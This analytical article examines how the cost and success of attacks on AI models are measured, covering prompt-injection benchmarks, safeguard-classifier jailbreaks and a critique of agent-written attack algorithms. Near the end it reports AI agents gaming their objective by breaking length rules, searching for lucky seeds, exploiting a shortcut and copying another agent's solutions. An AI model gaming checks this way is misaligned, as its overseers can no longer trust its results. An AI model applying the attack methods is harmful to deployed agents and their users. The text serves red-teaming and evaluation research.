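Nasr and colleagues allowed their search up to 800 queries per scenario, and Kurakin and colleagues allowed 25 for the open-model version of their attack. Both limits are on queries to the target, the usual way to describe an attacker's budget. But a query can be one short prompt or an agent run with a dozen tool calls, and a query count leaves out other resources the attacker uses.

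### Units of cost

The common units are these:

- A query is one input to the target system, together with its response. In tests of agents, it usually means one complete run.
- Tokens measure how much text the models read and write, including any model that the attacker uses to propose or grade attacks.
- Floating-point operations are the individual calculations that the hardware performs. A standard language model needs roughly two per parameter for every token it processes.
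- Money covers token fees or rented hardware, and also things like accounts and wages.
- Elapsed time is the time on the clock, which falls when attempts run in parallel.
- Human hours are the time people spend writing attacks and reading the replies.

Changing the unit can reverse a ranking. A standard GCG run makes 256,000 evaluations, 320 times as many as the search attack's 800 queries. Suppose that both target a model with 8 billion parameters, and that each GCG evaluation processes 100 tokens while each agent run processes 20,000. Suppose also that the search uses a model with 70 billion parameters, which processes 3,000 tokens for each candidate. GCG then needs about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations and the search about $6 \times 10^{17}$. Measured in queries, GCG is far more expensive, but measured in computation it is the cheaper attack. (These token counts are invented, and the estimate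 ignores savings from reusing earlier computation.)

Attacks that use the same number of tokens can also differ in cost. Nasr and colleagues kept their attacking model's system prompt fixed so that they could cache it, which makes the repeated tokens cheaper. Their search generates eight candidates per step. An attacker who runs all eight at once waits for one agent run instead of eight, but pays the same amount.

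Counting conversations instead of single prompts can also reverse which of two models looks weaker. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 commercial models, with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 prompts. Many of the attacks, such as role-play and rewording a refused request, are more often called jailbreaks in this field. Against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, single prompts succeeded 34.1% of the time and conversations 88.3%. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, the rates were 64.9% for single prompts and 30.9% for conversations.

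The unit can't be the only cause, because extra messages can only add chances of success, yet Nova Micro's rate was lower in conversations. This suggests that the two tests also used different attacks or requests. The conversations averaged about 4.8 prompts. If that average applies to Grok, and its success rate is measured per conversation, the attacker sent about 5.4 prompts per success in conversations, nearly twice the 2.9 sent with single prompts, even though the success rate was much higher in conversations.

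Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar reversal for the older Sonnet 4.5 operating a graphical interface with extended thinking. Added safeguards cut the attack success rate on one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The last two percentages match 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so a single scenario accounts for the rise. The safeguards probably did increase the number of attempts needed per success, but the success rate within 200 attempts doesn't show this.

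### Finding an attack, running it and using it again

An attacker may pay a great deal to find a method, less to run it on a new target, and almost nothing to send a finished text again. Let $F$ be the cost of finding the method, $c$ the cost of each later attempt, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $n$ the number of attempts. The average cost per success is then about

$$\frac{F + nc}{np} = \frac{F}{np} + \frac{c}{p}$$

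Suppose the method costs $10,000 to find, each attempt costs 10 cents and 5% of attempts succeed. The average cost per success is then about $2,000 after 100 attempts and $2.20 after a million.

OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, has an unusually large $F$. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI trained it against a set of defending models, using as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training jobs. A count of GPT-Red's queries to a new target does not include that training.

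Other studies leave out different parts of the work behind an attack. Nasr and colleagues' search starts from scratch in each scenario, so its query count covers most of the work of finding an attack. Anthropic ran its coding tests of Claude Opus 5 with Shade, an attack tool from Gray Swan. Shade had already optimised its attacks on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios, but Anthropic counted only the attempts on the newer model. Gray Swan's own benchmarks reuse attacks that people wrote in competitions, and the attempt count excludes the work of writing them. One attempt in such a benchmark may therefore represent far more work than one query in Nasr and colleagues' search.

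Finished attack texts take little effort to send but become less useful when the target changes, as Jain and colleagues found when they replayed successful inputs against other models. Defenders can also make a known method less effective. According to Help Net Security, an early version of GPT-Red found a method, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI trains its production models on GPT-Red's attacks, and the method now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker using it now needs more than ten attempts per success on average, up from about one.

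### Expected cost per success

Suppose an attacker has a method and repeats it until it works. The first attempt always takes place. The second takes place only if the first fails, which has probability $1-p$, the third only if the first two fail, and so on. The expected number of attempts is

$$1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{p}$$

If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost per success is $c/p$. At a success rate of 4.7%, an attacker needs about 21 attempts on average to succeed once.

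The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that nobody detects and stops the attacker. It also assumes that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked.

An attacker who needs to break one particular scenario needs more attempts on average when the chance of success varies between scenarios. Suppose the success probability is 9% in half of the scenarios and 0.4% in the other half. The average is still 4.7%, but a scenario in the first half takes about 11 attempts on average and one in the second half takes 250. An attacker given a random scenario needs about 131 attempts on average. If success is impossible in any scenario, that average is infinite.

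An attacker who doesn't care which scenario works can try each one once, and needs 21 attempts on average, as the formula predicts, because every attempt is a fresh draw from the whole population of scenarios. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that reaches millions of users once each with a state that tries thousands of variations on one target. The single-attempt rate correctly predicts the average number of attempts per success for the phishing campaign, but can be badly wrong for the state.

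Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one repeated many times, so the attacks may not be independent. A thousand rewordings of one idea count as a thousand attempts but may test only a handful of weaknesses. Zorz also reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

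Anthropic says that results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which tests tool use, but VentureBeat presents the rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%) as Shade's results in coding environments. Gray Swan built ART from attacks that competitors had written against various models, choosing those that worked on several. Each attempt therefore uses one of these existing attacks, with no new optimisation against Opus 4.5.

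Shade's coding results were much lower. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. Using 4.7% as the single-attempt coding rate would have overestimated the 0.3% risk about sixteenfold.

Even the ART chart names the unit differently from the system card's text. Willison describes the chart's subtitle as "At k queries", while the text refers to attempts. The card also gives one set of results for indirect injections alone and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The chart title Willison transcribes, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", could fit either set.

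The 63.0% success rate at a hundred attempts is far below the 99% that independent attempts with equal chances would give. The effect on cost depends on how often further attempts break the cases that are still unbroken. The unbroken share fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37.0% after a hundred, as it would if each attempt had a constant 0.65% chance of success. The right-hand columns show the same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro, using the chart's rates of 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0%.

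| Stage | Opus 4.5: chance per attempt | Opus 4.5: attempts per success | Gemini 3 Pro: chance per attempt | Gemini 3 Pro: attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st attempt | 4.7% | 21 | 12.5% | 8 |
| 2nd to 10th | 3.9% | 25 | 8.5% | 12 |
| 11th to 100th | 0.65% | 154 | 1.8% | 57 |

For Opus 4.5, breaking a case that has withstood ten attempts takes about seven times as many attempts as the formula $c/p$ predicts, so a sensible attacker with other targets would move on.

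VentureBeat claims that Opus 4.5's advantage "compounds over repeated attempts". In the table, an attacker needs two to three times as many attempts against Opus as against Gemini to reach the same success rate, whether that rate is low or high, so the advantage persists but does not compound. Between one attempt and a hundred, the gap between their attack success rates grows from 8 to 29 percentage points, but the ratio of Gemini's rate to Opus's falls from 2.7 to 1.5 because no rate can go above 100%.

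Most attackers would set a limit. Let $S(k)$ be the share of scenarios still unbroken after $k$ attempts. If the attacker stops at the first success and gives up after $K$ failures, the expected cost per success is

$$\frac{c\,\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} S(k)}{1 - S(K)}$$

The number of attempts per success is the average number of attempts per scenario, including scenarios where the attack never works, divided by the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks. The stage-by-stage chances in the table imply that an attacker needs about 21 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 with a limit of one attempt per scenario, 25 with a limit of ten, and 85 with a limit of a hundred. The last figure is approximate because it depends on how the unbroken share falls between the published points.

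### Developers' figures from 2026

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table shows the results with extended thinking and without added safeguards. The last column shows how many scenarios would be expected to have at least one success if every attempt were independent and equally likely to work.

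| Environment | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Graphical computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

Computer use is the extreme case. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or one in 185, but all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker needed about 13 attempts per success in that scenario, while all 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. The average success rate was therefore far from the actual rate in every scenario.

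Readers can easily mistake the share of all attempts that succeed for the success rate of a first attempt. VentureBeat writes that Shade succeeded in 7.03% of "single attempts" against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding. The Opus 5 card gives the same 7.03% as the share of all attempts that succeeded, with 200 attempts per scenario. The two rates would differ if the attacker improved with each attempt.

The denominator of the success rate can also differ between tests. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and calculated the success rate over the attacks each model encountered. That number varied because models take different routes through a website. The newer browser test uses only environments in which the model always encounters the attack, so the denominator is the same for every model.

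The best figures for comparing companies come from the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. It replaced ART in Anthropic's reports because recent Claude models had scored near the maximum there. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a competition, again selected because they worked across models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

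| Model | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These models faced the same attacks under the same counting rule. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. This difference could only help the competitors, so it can't explain Claude's lead. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that produced the attacks. With only 28 scenarios, the small gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is weak evidence that one is more resistant than the other. The attacks were also written in advance, and the order could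 change if each attacker optimised against one model.

OpenAI's figure for GPT-Red comes from a different kind of test and is not comparable with Anthropic's percentages. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. On the Gray Swan benchmark, which uses indirect attacks, a single attempt against the same model succeeds 3.1% of the time, or about one in 32. OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so the 0.05% is the success rate of an attacker that the model has already learned to resist.

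Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly because of its results in graphical computer use. A buyer who saw only the adaptive tests might conclude that Haiku 5.5 was as safe as the more expensive models.

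### Median queries and unfinished searches

Two systems can have nearly the same attack success rate after hundreds of queries even though one takes much more effort to break. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries that their search needed for its first success. Against undefended Llama 3.3 70B, the search broke every scenario with a median of 14 queries. Against the Meta-SecAlign version, it broke 96% with a median of 37. The training therefore increased the median number of queries by a factor of 2.6.

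With eight candidates per step, 14 queries take two steps and 37 take five. The difference might be a few minutes for an attacker who runs each step's candidates in parallel.

These medians leave out scenarios that the search failed to break within 800 queries. This makes little difference for Llama or Meta-SecAlign but a large one for GPT-5 Mini. With Spotlighting, GPT-5 Mini's reported median is 73.5 queries, but that covers only the 47% of scenarios where the search succeeded. The other 53% would take more than 800 queries or can't be broken at all, so the median over all scenarios is above 800.

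| Target | ASR | Median, successes only | Median, all scenarios | Queries spent on failures, per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 96% | 37 | 37 or slightly more | 33 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 58 | 58 to 800 | 267 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Prompt Sandwiching | 69% | 38 | 38 to 800 | 359 |
| GPT-5 Mini, MELON | 71% | 110 | 110 to 800 | 327 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 47% | 73.5 | Above 800 | 902 |

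The last column assumes the attacker uses all 800 queries before giving up. With Spotlighting, for example, 53 failed searches use 42,400 queries for every 47 successful ones, or about 902 per success, not counting the queries used in the successful searches.

Judged by the published median, Prompt Sandwiching seems to make GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, since the median falls from 58 to 38. But the search also failed more often, and a defence that stops the slowest attacks removes them from the median. MELON likewise seems to demand more effort than Spotlighting, 110 queries against 73.5, although the median over all scenarios is higher with Spotlighting. (With only one search per scenario, small differences in these medians are unreliable.)

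Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They call these cases censored, because the time of death is unknown but must be later than the end of the trial. A search that stops at 800 queries without success is censored at 800. Dropping that search from the data understates the number of queries an attack needs, and so does recording it as a success at 800 queries, though by less.

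If every search has the same limit, the simplest solution is to plot the share of all scenarios broken after each number of queries. The median is the point where the curve reaches 50%, and if the curve never gets there, the median is above the limit. Some searches stop early for other reasons, such as a crash or an exhausted budget. The Kaplan–Meier estimator can handle these:

$$\hat S(k) = \prod_{j \le k}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

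Here $n_j$ is the number of searches still running just before query $j$, and $d_j$ is the number that succeed at that query. Suppose that of ten searches, four succeed at query 50, three crash at query 100, and one of the remaining three succeeds at query 200. The estimated unbroken share is $\frac{6}{10} \times \frac{2}{3}$, or 40%. Counting the crashes as failed attacks would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 29%. The method requires that searches that stop without success do so for reasons unrelated to how hard the scenario is. If the experimenters abandon searches that look hopeless, the estimate will make the system look weaker than it is.

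The query limit also affects the number of queries per success. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker who gave up at 200 would waste far fewer queries on failures and lose few successes. They suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel searches than in one longer search. Their results therefore apply to one way of using 800 queries, and a better strategy could break the same scenarios with fewer.

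### Whether a higher cost counts as security

Nasr and colleagues don't count a few days of GPU time as real protection, but they do count the computation needed to break encryption. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of trying every key while adding almost no work for the defender. Nobody has shown that a prompt-injection defence scales this way. Meta-SecAlign's increase from 14 to 37 queries is a fixed factor, and cheaper or better attacking models could cancel it.

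Cost per success matters because some attackers are motivated by profit. If a defence raises the cost of a success above the expected gain, these attackers have no reason to continue, even though the attack is still possible.

At the query counts above, however, the cost of computation alone would deter few attackers. The table doesn't give prices, but if each query cost 10 cents, including the attacking model, the median successful search would cost $1.40 against Llama and $3.70 against Meta-SecAlign. Even 900 queries would cost $90, which is little for someone who expects to empty a bank account.

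Anthropic calls its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive" because the attacker can optimise against the exact scenarios and try many times in each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and every further attempt raises the risk of detection, which may limit how many attempts they make even if they could afford more.

The effect of detection is easy to add to the formula. Let $d$ be the probability that a failed attempt leads someone to block the attacker's account, email address or website. Each account then ends in either a success or a block, and the chance of success is

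$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

If 4.7% of attempts succeed and 10% of failures get the account blocked, an account has a 33% chance of succeeding before it is blocked, so the attacker uses about three accounts per success. At a hypothetical $50 per account, this adds about $150 to the $2 or so that 21 queries would cost. Under these assumptions, monitoring raises the cost far more than tripling the number of queries would.

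This protection weakens when the attacker can practise elsewhere. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. According to Help Net Security, GPT-Red first practised in a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the live agent: cutting one item's price to 50 cents, listing an expensive new item at that price, and cancelling another customer's order. The operator of a real system could not see or block the failed attempts made in such a simulation.

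Blocking also does little against an attacker who needs only one attempt per victim. Anthropic points out that one text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim. If an injection worked on 0.2% of a million agents, it would succeed 2,000 times. The agents' results wouldn't be independent, because many would run on the same model and read the same text, so a given text might fail or succeed on almost all of them.

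## Attack algorithms written by AI agents, compared with published ones

In most of the automated attacks described so far, such as TAP and Nasr and colleagues' search, a language model writes the attack text. In *Claudini*, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, an AI agent instead writes a program, usually related to GCG, that uses the target's gradients to search for the attack text. The finished program runs without the agent.

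An algorithm can run on any number of targets, so its developers can build it on one set of cases and test it on another. Comparing it with older algorithms is therefore much like any comparison in machine learning and open to the same mistakes, such as carefully tuning the new method but running the old ones with their default settings.

### The loop and its budget

The design copies autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, in which a coding agent keeps revising the code that trains a small language model. Panfilov and colleagues gave their agent, in most experiments Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attacks, the losses that each had reached, a scoring script and access to a computing cluster. In every round the agent does four things:

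1. It reads the earlier results and the code behind them.
2. It designs a new attack algorithm and writes it as a Python class.
3. It submits a job that runs the algorithm on a set of training targets.
4. It reads the resulting token-forcing loss and uses it to plan the next round.

Each new method joins the library, so later rounds can build on it. A run lasts about 100 rounds, and each method is numbered by its round, so v82 comes from round 82.

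Every method gets the same length of attack string and the same number of floating-point operations per attack. The backward pass, which yields gradients, counts for twice as many operations as the forward pass. Limiting operations is fairer than limiting steps, because some steps take far more computation than others. A standard GCG step runs the model on 512 candidates. One step of v63, an agent-written method, improves six strings at once and uses roughly a twentieth as many operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the usual limit of $10^{17}$ operations allows about 550 standard GCG steps on the short strings used in development, or approximately one ordinary GCG run.

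### Two experiments

The first experiment is a jailbreak of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies a message as safe or unsafe under a safety policy it is given. The attack adds 30 tokens to a harmful query to make the model skip its reasoning and return "safe". The agent developed its methods on a single harmful query, with $10^{15}$ operations per attack. The researchers then tested them on 40 other queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times as many operations per attack. They repeated the whole run with a second agent that couldn't see the first one's results.

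A success here means the filter let the message through. An attacker would still need the model behind the filter to answer the question with the same 30 junk tokens attached to it.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested the agent's algorithms on a model and a task it had never seen. The agent had developed the algorithms to force a model to output ten random tokens, working first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then Llama-2-7B, then Gemma-7B. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the researchers expected this task to measure only the quality of the search. They then ran the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, in the forced-word test. Each of the 50 test cases had an ordinary instruction from the user and a document containing an order to print one word, followed by 20 optimised tokens.

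The table gives the best published and the best agent-written method in each test, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Target | Cases | Best published method | Best agent-written method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40 | 47.5% (33% to 63%) | 80% (65% to 90%) |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 50 | 82% (69% to 90%) | 100% (93% to 100%) |

The unit is one optimisation run per case, and the target answers the final string once, always choosing its most probable token.

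On the safeguard model, the agent's method leads by 32.5 points, with a standard confidence interval of about 13 to 52 points. It is probably better, but the size of its advantage is quite uncertain. For Meta-SecAlign, the published totals allow a sharper test than usual because the agent's method succeeded in all 50 cases, including the nine that the baseline missed. The exact two-sided McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.004.

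Smaller gaps in the same experiment are weaker evidence that one method is better than another. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a method written by the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 92% of cases and one written by Opus 4.6 in 84%. The difference is four cases out of 50, which could easily be chance.

### Picking the winner on the test set

For each safeguard run, Panfilov and colleagues report the version with the highest ASR on the 40 test queries. A version that comes first among many is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so its score is too high on average. Suppose ten late versions all had a true success rate of 70%, and only chance separated them. The best of the ten would score about 81% on average. (This treats their luck as independent. They share the same 40 queries, so the real effect is probably smaller.)

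This kind of luck can inflate the 80% but is unlikely to have produced the whole lead. If all 200 versions from the two runs had a true success rate of 47.5%, the chance that any of them would succeed on 32 of 40 queries is at most about 0.5%. The best baseline, an improved GCG called I-GCG, was also chosen by its test result, though it was compared with only 32 other methods. The agent's methods also had a lower token-forcing loss on the test queries, which is a finer measure than the number of successes.

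| Method | ASR on the test queries | Loss on the test queries | Loss on the training query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, run 2 (v100) | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Agent, run 1 (v53) | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I-GCG | 47.5% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the agent's two winning versions, v53 and v100, have a higher training loss than all three published methods, even though the agent's job was to lower that loss. Choosing by training loss would therefore have ruled them out. Results on the one training query evidently predict results on the other 40 poorly, and the researchers found good versions by looking at the test results. They could have avoided this by using some of the queries to choose a version and reporting the ASR on the rest.

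The Meta-SecAlign result is cleaner because version v82 had the lowest training loss of its run, so the researchers could have picked it without looking at the test results. They did look at test results for other versions, though. An appendix lists results for v63 because it "excels on SecAlign", even though it narrowly missed their rule for inclusion.

### Tuned and untuned baselines

An AI agent that works on a method for a hundred rounds will improve it even without a new idea, because it keeps adjusting hyperparameters, the numerical settings such as the learning rate or the number of strings to optimise at once. A fair comparison tunes the old methods just as thoroughly. Panfilov and colleagues did this by giving each of the 25 best published methods 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next.

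Tuning had a large effect. For I-GCG with an add-on called LSGM, it cut the loss on held-out random targets from 4.02 to 2.45. The tuned method would have looked like an impressive advance if a paper had presented it under a new name and compared it with the default settings.

The agent still clearly beat Optuna on Qwen. The sixth version of its algorithm had a lower training loss than the best of Optuna's 2,500 trials, and version 82 had less than a tenth of the loss of Optuna's best. Optuna can change only the numbers in an algorithm, while the agent can also rewrite the algorithm's structure.

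However, Optuna worked on one model and the agent on three, which gives the agent an advantage when the test covers several models. The next table shows the held-out loss on random targets. The agent never worked on Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3-8B. ADC is a published method that optimises a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
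|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Best baseline after tuning | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent, v82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Agent, v53 (separate run from the safeguard v53) | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |

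Tuning improved ADC on Qwen but made it worse on every other model, so some of the tuned baselines were tuned for the wrong test. Scoring each Optuna trial on all three development models would have produced a stronger baseline.

The agent's methods also don't beat the published ones on every model. On Llama-2-7B, v82 does worse than plain GCG, even though the agent ran 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC with its default settings beats both of the agent's methods. The agent's lower average comes mainly from Qwen and Llama-3-8B. Meta-SecAlign also belongs to the Llama 3 family, which may help explain why the agent's algorithms did so well against it.

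In the safeguard experiment, the baseline score of 47.5% seems to come from default settings, because the paper describes Optuna tuning only for the random-token task and doesn't mark any safeguard baseline as tuned. The agent had 100 rounds to adapt its methods to this particular model, which makes the comparison weaker than the one on the random-token task. It is unknown how much of the agent's 32.5-point lead would remain with equal tuning.

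### What changed between the two versions

The success rates in *Claudini*, including the baselines', differ between versions. The first version reported up to 40% for the agent's methods on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and at most 10% for existing ones. The revised abstract gives 80% and under 50%. The website of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has an entry with each set of figures, so both sets may well appear in later papers.

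On Meta-SecAlign-70B, the agent's best method stayed at 100% while the best baseline rose from 56% to 82%.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard model, best published method | at most 10% | 47.5% |
| Safeguard model, best agent-written method | 40% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, best published method | 56% | 82% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, best agent-written method | 100% | 100% |

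The second safeguard run produced the 80%, but a better algorithm can't be the main reason for the increase, because the ASR of v53, the winner of the first run, also rose. The revised paper reports 75% for v53 in its main results, but an appendix still gives 40%, which matches the first version's headline. The researchers most likely changed the test conditions in a way that made every attack more successful. The abstracts don't say which condition changed.

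For Meta-SecAlign, the revised paper attributes the 82% to a baseline tuned with Optuna, so better tuning may account for some of the rise.

The agent's lead on the safeguard model hardly changed in percentage points, from at least 30 to 32.5, but as a ratio it fell from at least four to 1.7. On Meta-SecAlign, the lead shrank from 44 points to 18. The agent's methods come first in both versions, but a reader of the first would have thought that existing attacks barely worked on the safeguard model, when under other conditions they succeed almost half of the time.

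### Why 82% and 96% can both be right

The revised abstract states that "the best prior automated methods only achieve 82%" on Meta-SecAlign-70B. Nasr and colleagues' earlier automated search had an attack success rate of 96% on that model. The two figures don't conflict, because they measure different things.

Nasr and colleagues' search works without gradients and has to make an agent complete the attacker's task in AgentDojo. In *Claudini*, the attacker has the model's weights, optimises 20 tokens and succeeds when the model prints a word. The "prior automated methods" in the abstract are earlier algorithms of the kind tested in *Claudini*. Neither percentage shows how the other attack would do in the same test, so v82's 100% doesn't show that it is stronger than Nasr and colleagues' search.

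There is also a difference in what the attacker can deliver. Panfilov and colleagues optimised and tested sequences of token numbers that they fed directly to the model. Some of these sequences, written out as text, would turn into different tokens when the model read them back. Someone who plants an injection in a web page can only plant text, so the rate for usable attacks may be below 100%. (The researchers also ran the 70-billion-parameter model in a compressed 4-bit form, which could behave slightly differently from the original.)

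### The cost of discovery

The budget of $10^{17}$ or $10^{18}$ operations covers one attack by a finished algorithm, not the work of inventing it. In the earlier formula for cost per success, the experiments hold $c$ equal and leave out $F$.

The part of $F$ used on trial attacks can be worked out, and it was modest. In the safeguard experiment, 100 rounds on one query at $10^{15}$ operations come to $10^{17}$, a third of what a single test attack may use. In the random-token experiment, 100 rounds on five targets at $10^{17}$ operations each come to $5 \times 10^{19}$, about the same as running the finished algorithm on the 50 Meta-SecAlign cases. Optuna's 2,500 trials on the same five targets would have used 25 times as much.

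The agent's own computation is extra, and Panfilov and colleagues set no limit on it. A run with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool used 260 million tokens on the random-token task and took about 19 minutes per experiment, or some 32 hours for 100 experiments. The agents ran on subscription accounts, so there is no bill for the run. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, it would cost $260, whereas Optuna has no such cost because it needs no language model.

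Someone choosing among existing algorithms can ignore this, since the researchers have released all the discovered methods, but an attacker who wants a new algorithm for one target has to count all of it. $F$ for the agent's methods should also include the years of human research behind the 33 attacks in its library, which the agent did not have to repeat.

### What the agent contributed

To find out how much the library mattered, Panfilov and colleagues repeated the random-token run on Qwen with GCG as the only starting method. The agents could still use the internet, but nobody told them to look for earlier work.

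| Agent | Best training loss, full library | Best training loss, GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

With GCG alone, Opus did worse than the best tuned published method, which reached 1.41. Opus reached 2.12 with the help of a published attack, Probe Sampling, which it found online and used with a small model it downloaded. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

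Agents with the full library mainly recombined its methods. The winner of the first safeguard run combines MAC, which averages the gradient over past steps to smooth out noise, with TAO, which ranks candidate tokens by how closely the change they make points in the gradient's direction. In the random-token run, Opus first put several techniques into one method and abandoned it. It then combined ADC with LSGM, which scales down the gradient as it passes through the model's normalisation layers. Opus later merged two ADC variants into v26, and v82 is the best of 46 versions of v26 with different settings.

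Kimi K2.6 also combined ADC with LSGM in its own run, with different settings, and reached a similar held-out loss (0.24, against 0.26 for v82). The researchers suspect that the combination is a local optimum, meaning that small changes can't improve it, though better designs may exist. But both agents had read the same library, so they may have chosen the same two methods only because they were easy to find there.

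New ideas were rare, and most were ways to escape when the search gets stuck. Version v86 counts how long each string has gone without improvement and then replaces some of its tokens at random. The best loss from that line of work was 0.37, worse than the retuned merger's 0.12. In the second safeguard run, the winning algorithm did include an escape mechanism. It searches until it stops improving, changes a few tokens, searches briefly again and keeps the result if it is better. This is iterated local search, a long-established technique that the agent applied in a new setting.

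The researchers call their results a lower bound on what such agents can do, because the loop lets the agent learn only from complete attack runs, while a person would also test unfinished ideas. That is plausible, but they didn't test another design.

None of this makes the attacks less effective, but it limits how much of the research can be credited to the agent. When given 33 attack methods invented by people, an agent combined and tuned them to produce better attacks than Optuna did by tuning settings alone. Without those methods to start from, the agent's attacks performed worse than tuned versions of them.

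People also intervened during the runs. They switched the agent from one model to the next when progress stalled, and they told GPT-5.5 to stop using a shortcut. In the GCG-only experiment, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude run was competing for the same processors, looked up Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run, rewound the conversation to an earlier point and resumed from there. Otherwise, the GCG-only result would have measured the effect of the library, which the experiment was meant to avoid.

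### Gaming the loss

Late in the first safeguard run, from about v95, Opus stopped finding real improvements and began to lower the training loss by other means. It made the attack string longer than the rules allowed and searched for a favourable random seed. It also started each run from the best string of the previous one, and finally tried every possible swap of two tokens. The training loss fell sharply, but the gain didn't carry over to the held-out queries. The instructions the researchers later released forbid methods from changing the string length or the budget.

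Testing on held-out cases exposed this because the agent had in effect memorised one query. Such testing could not expose what GPT-5.5 did on the random-token task, where the attack string is 15 tokens long and the target only ten, so the target fits inside the string. GPT-5.5 found this within eight attempts, and its method v13 starts by putting the target into the input, so the model only has to repeat it.

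| Method | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, shortcut (v13) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (v82) | 0.12 | 0.26 |
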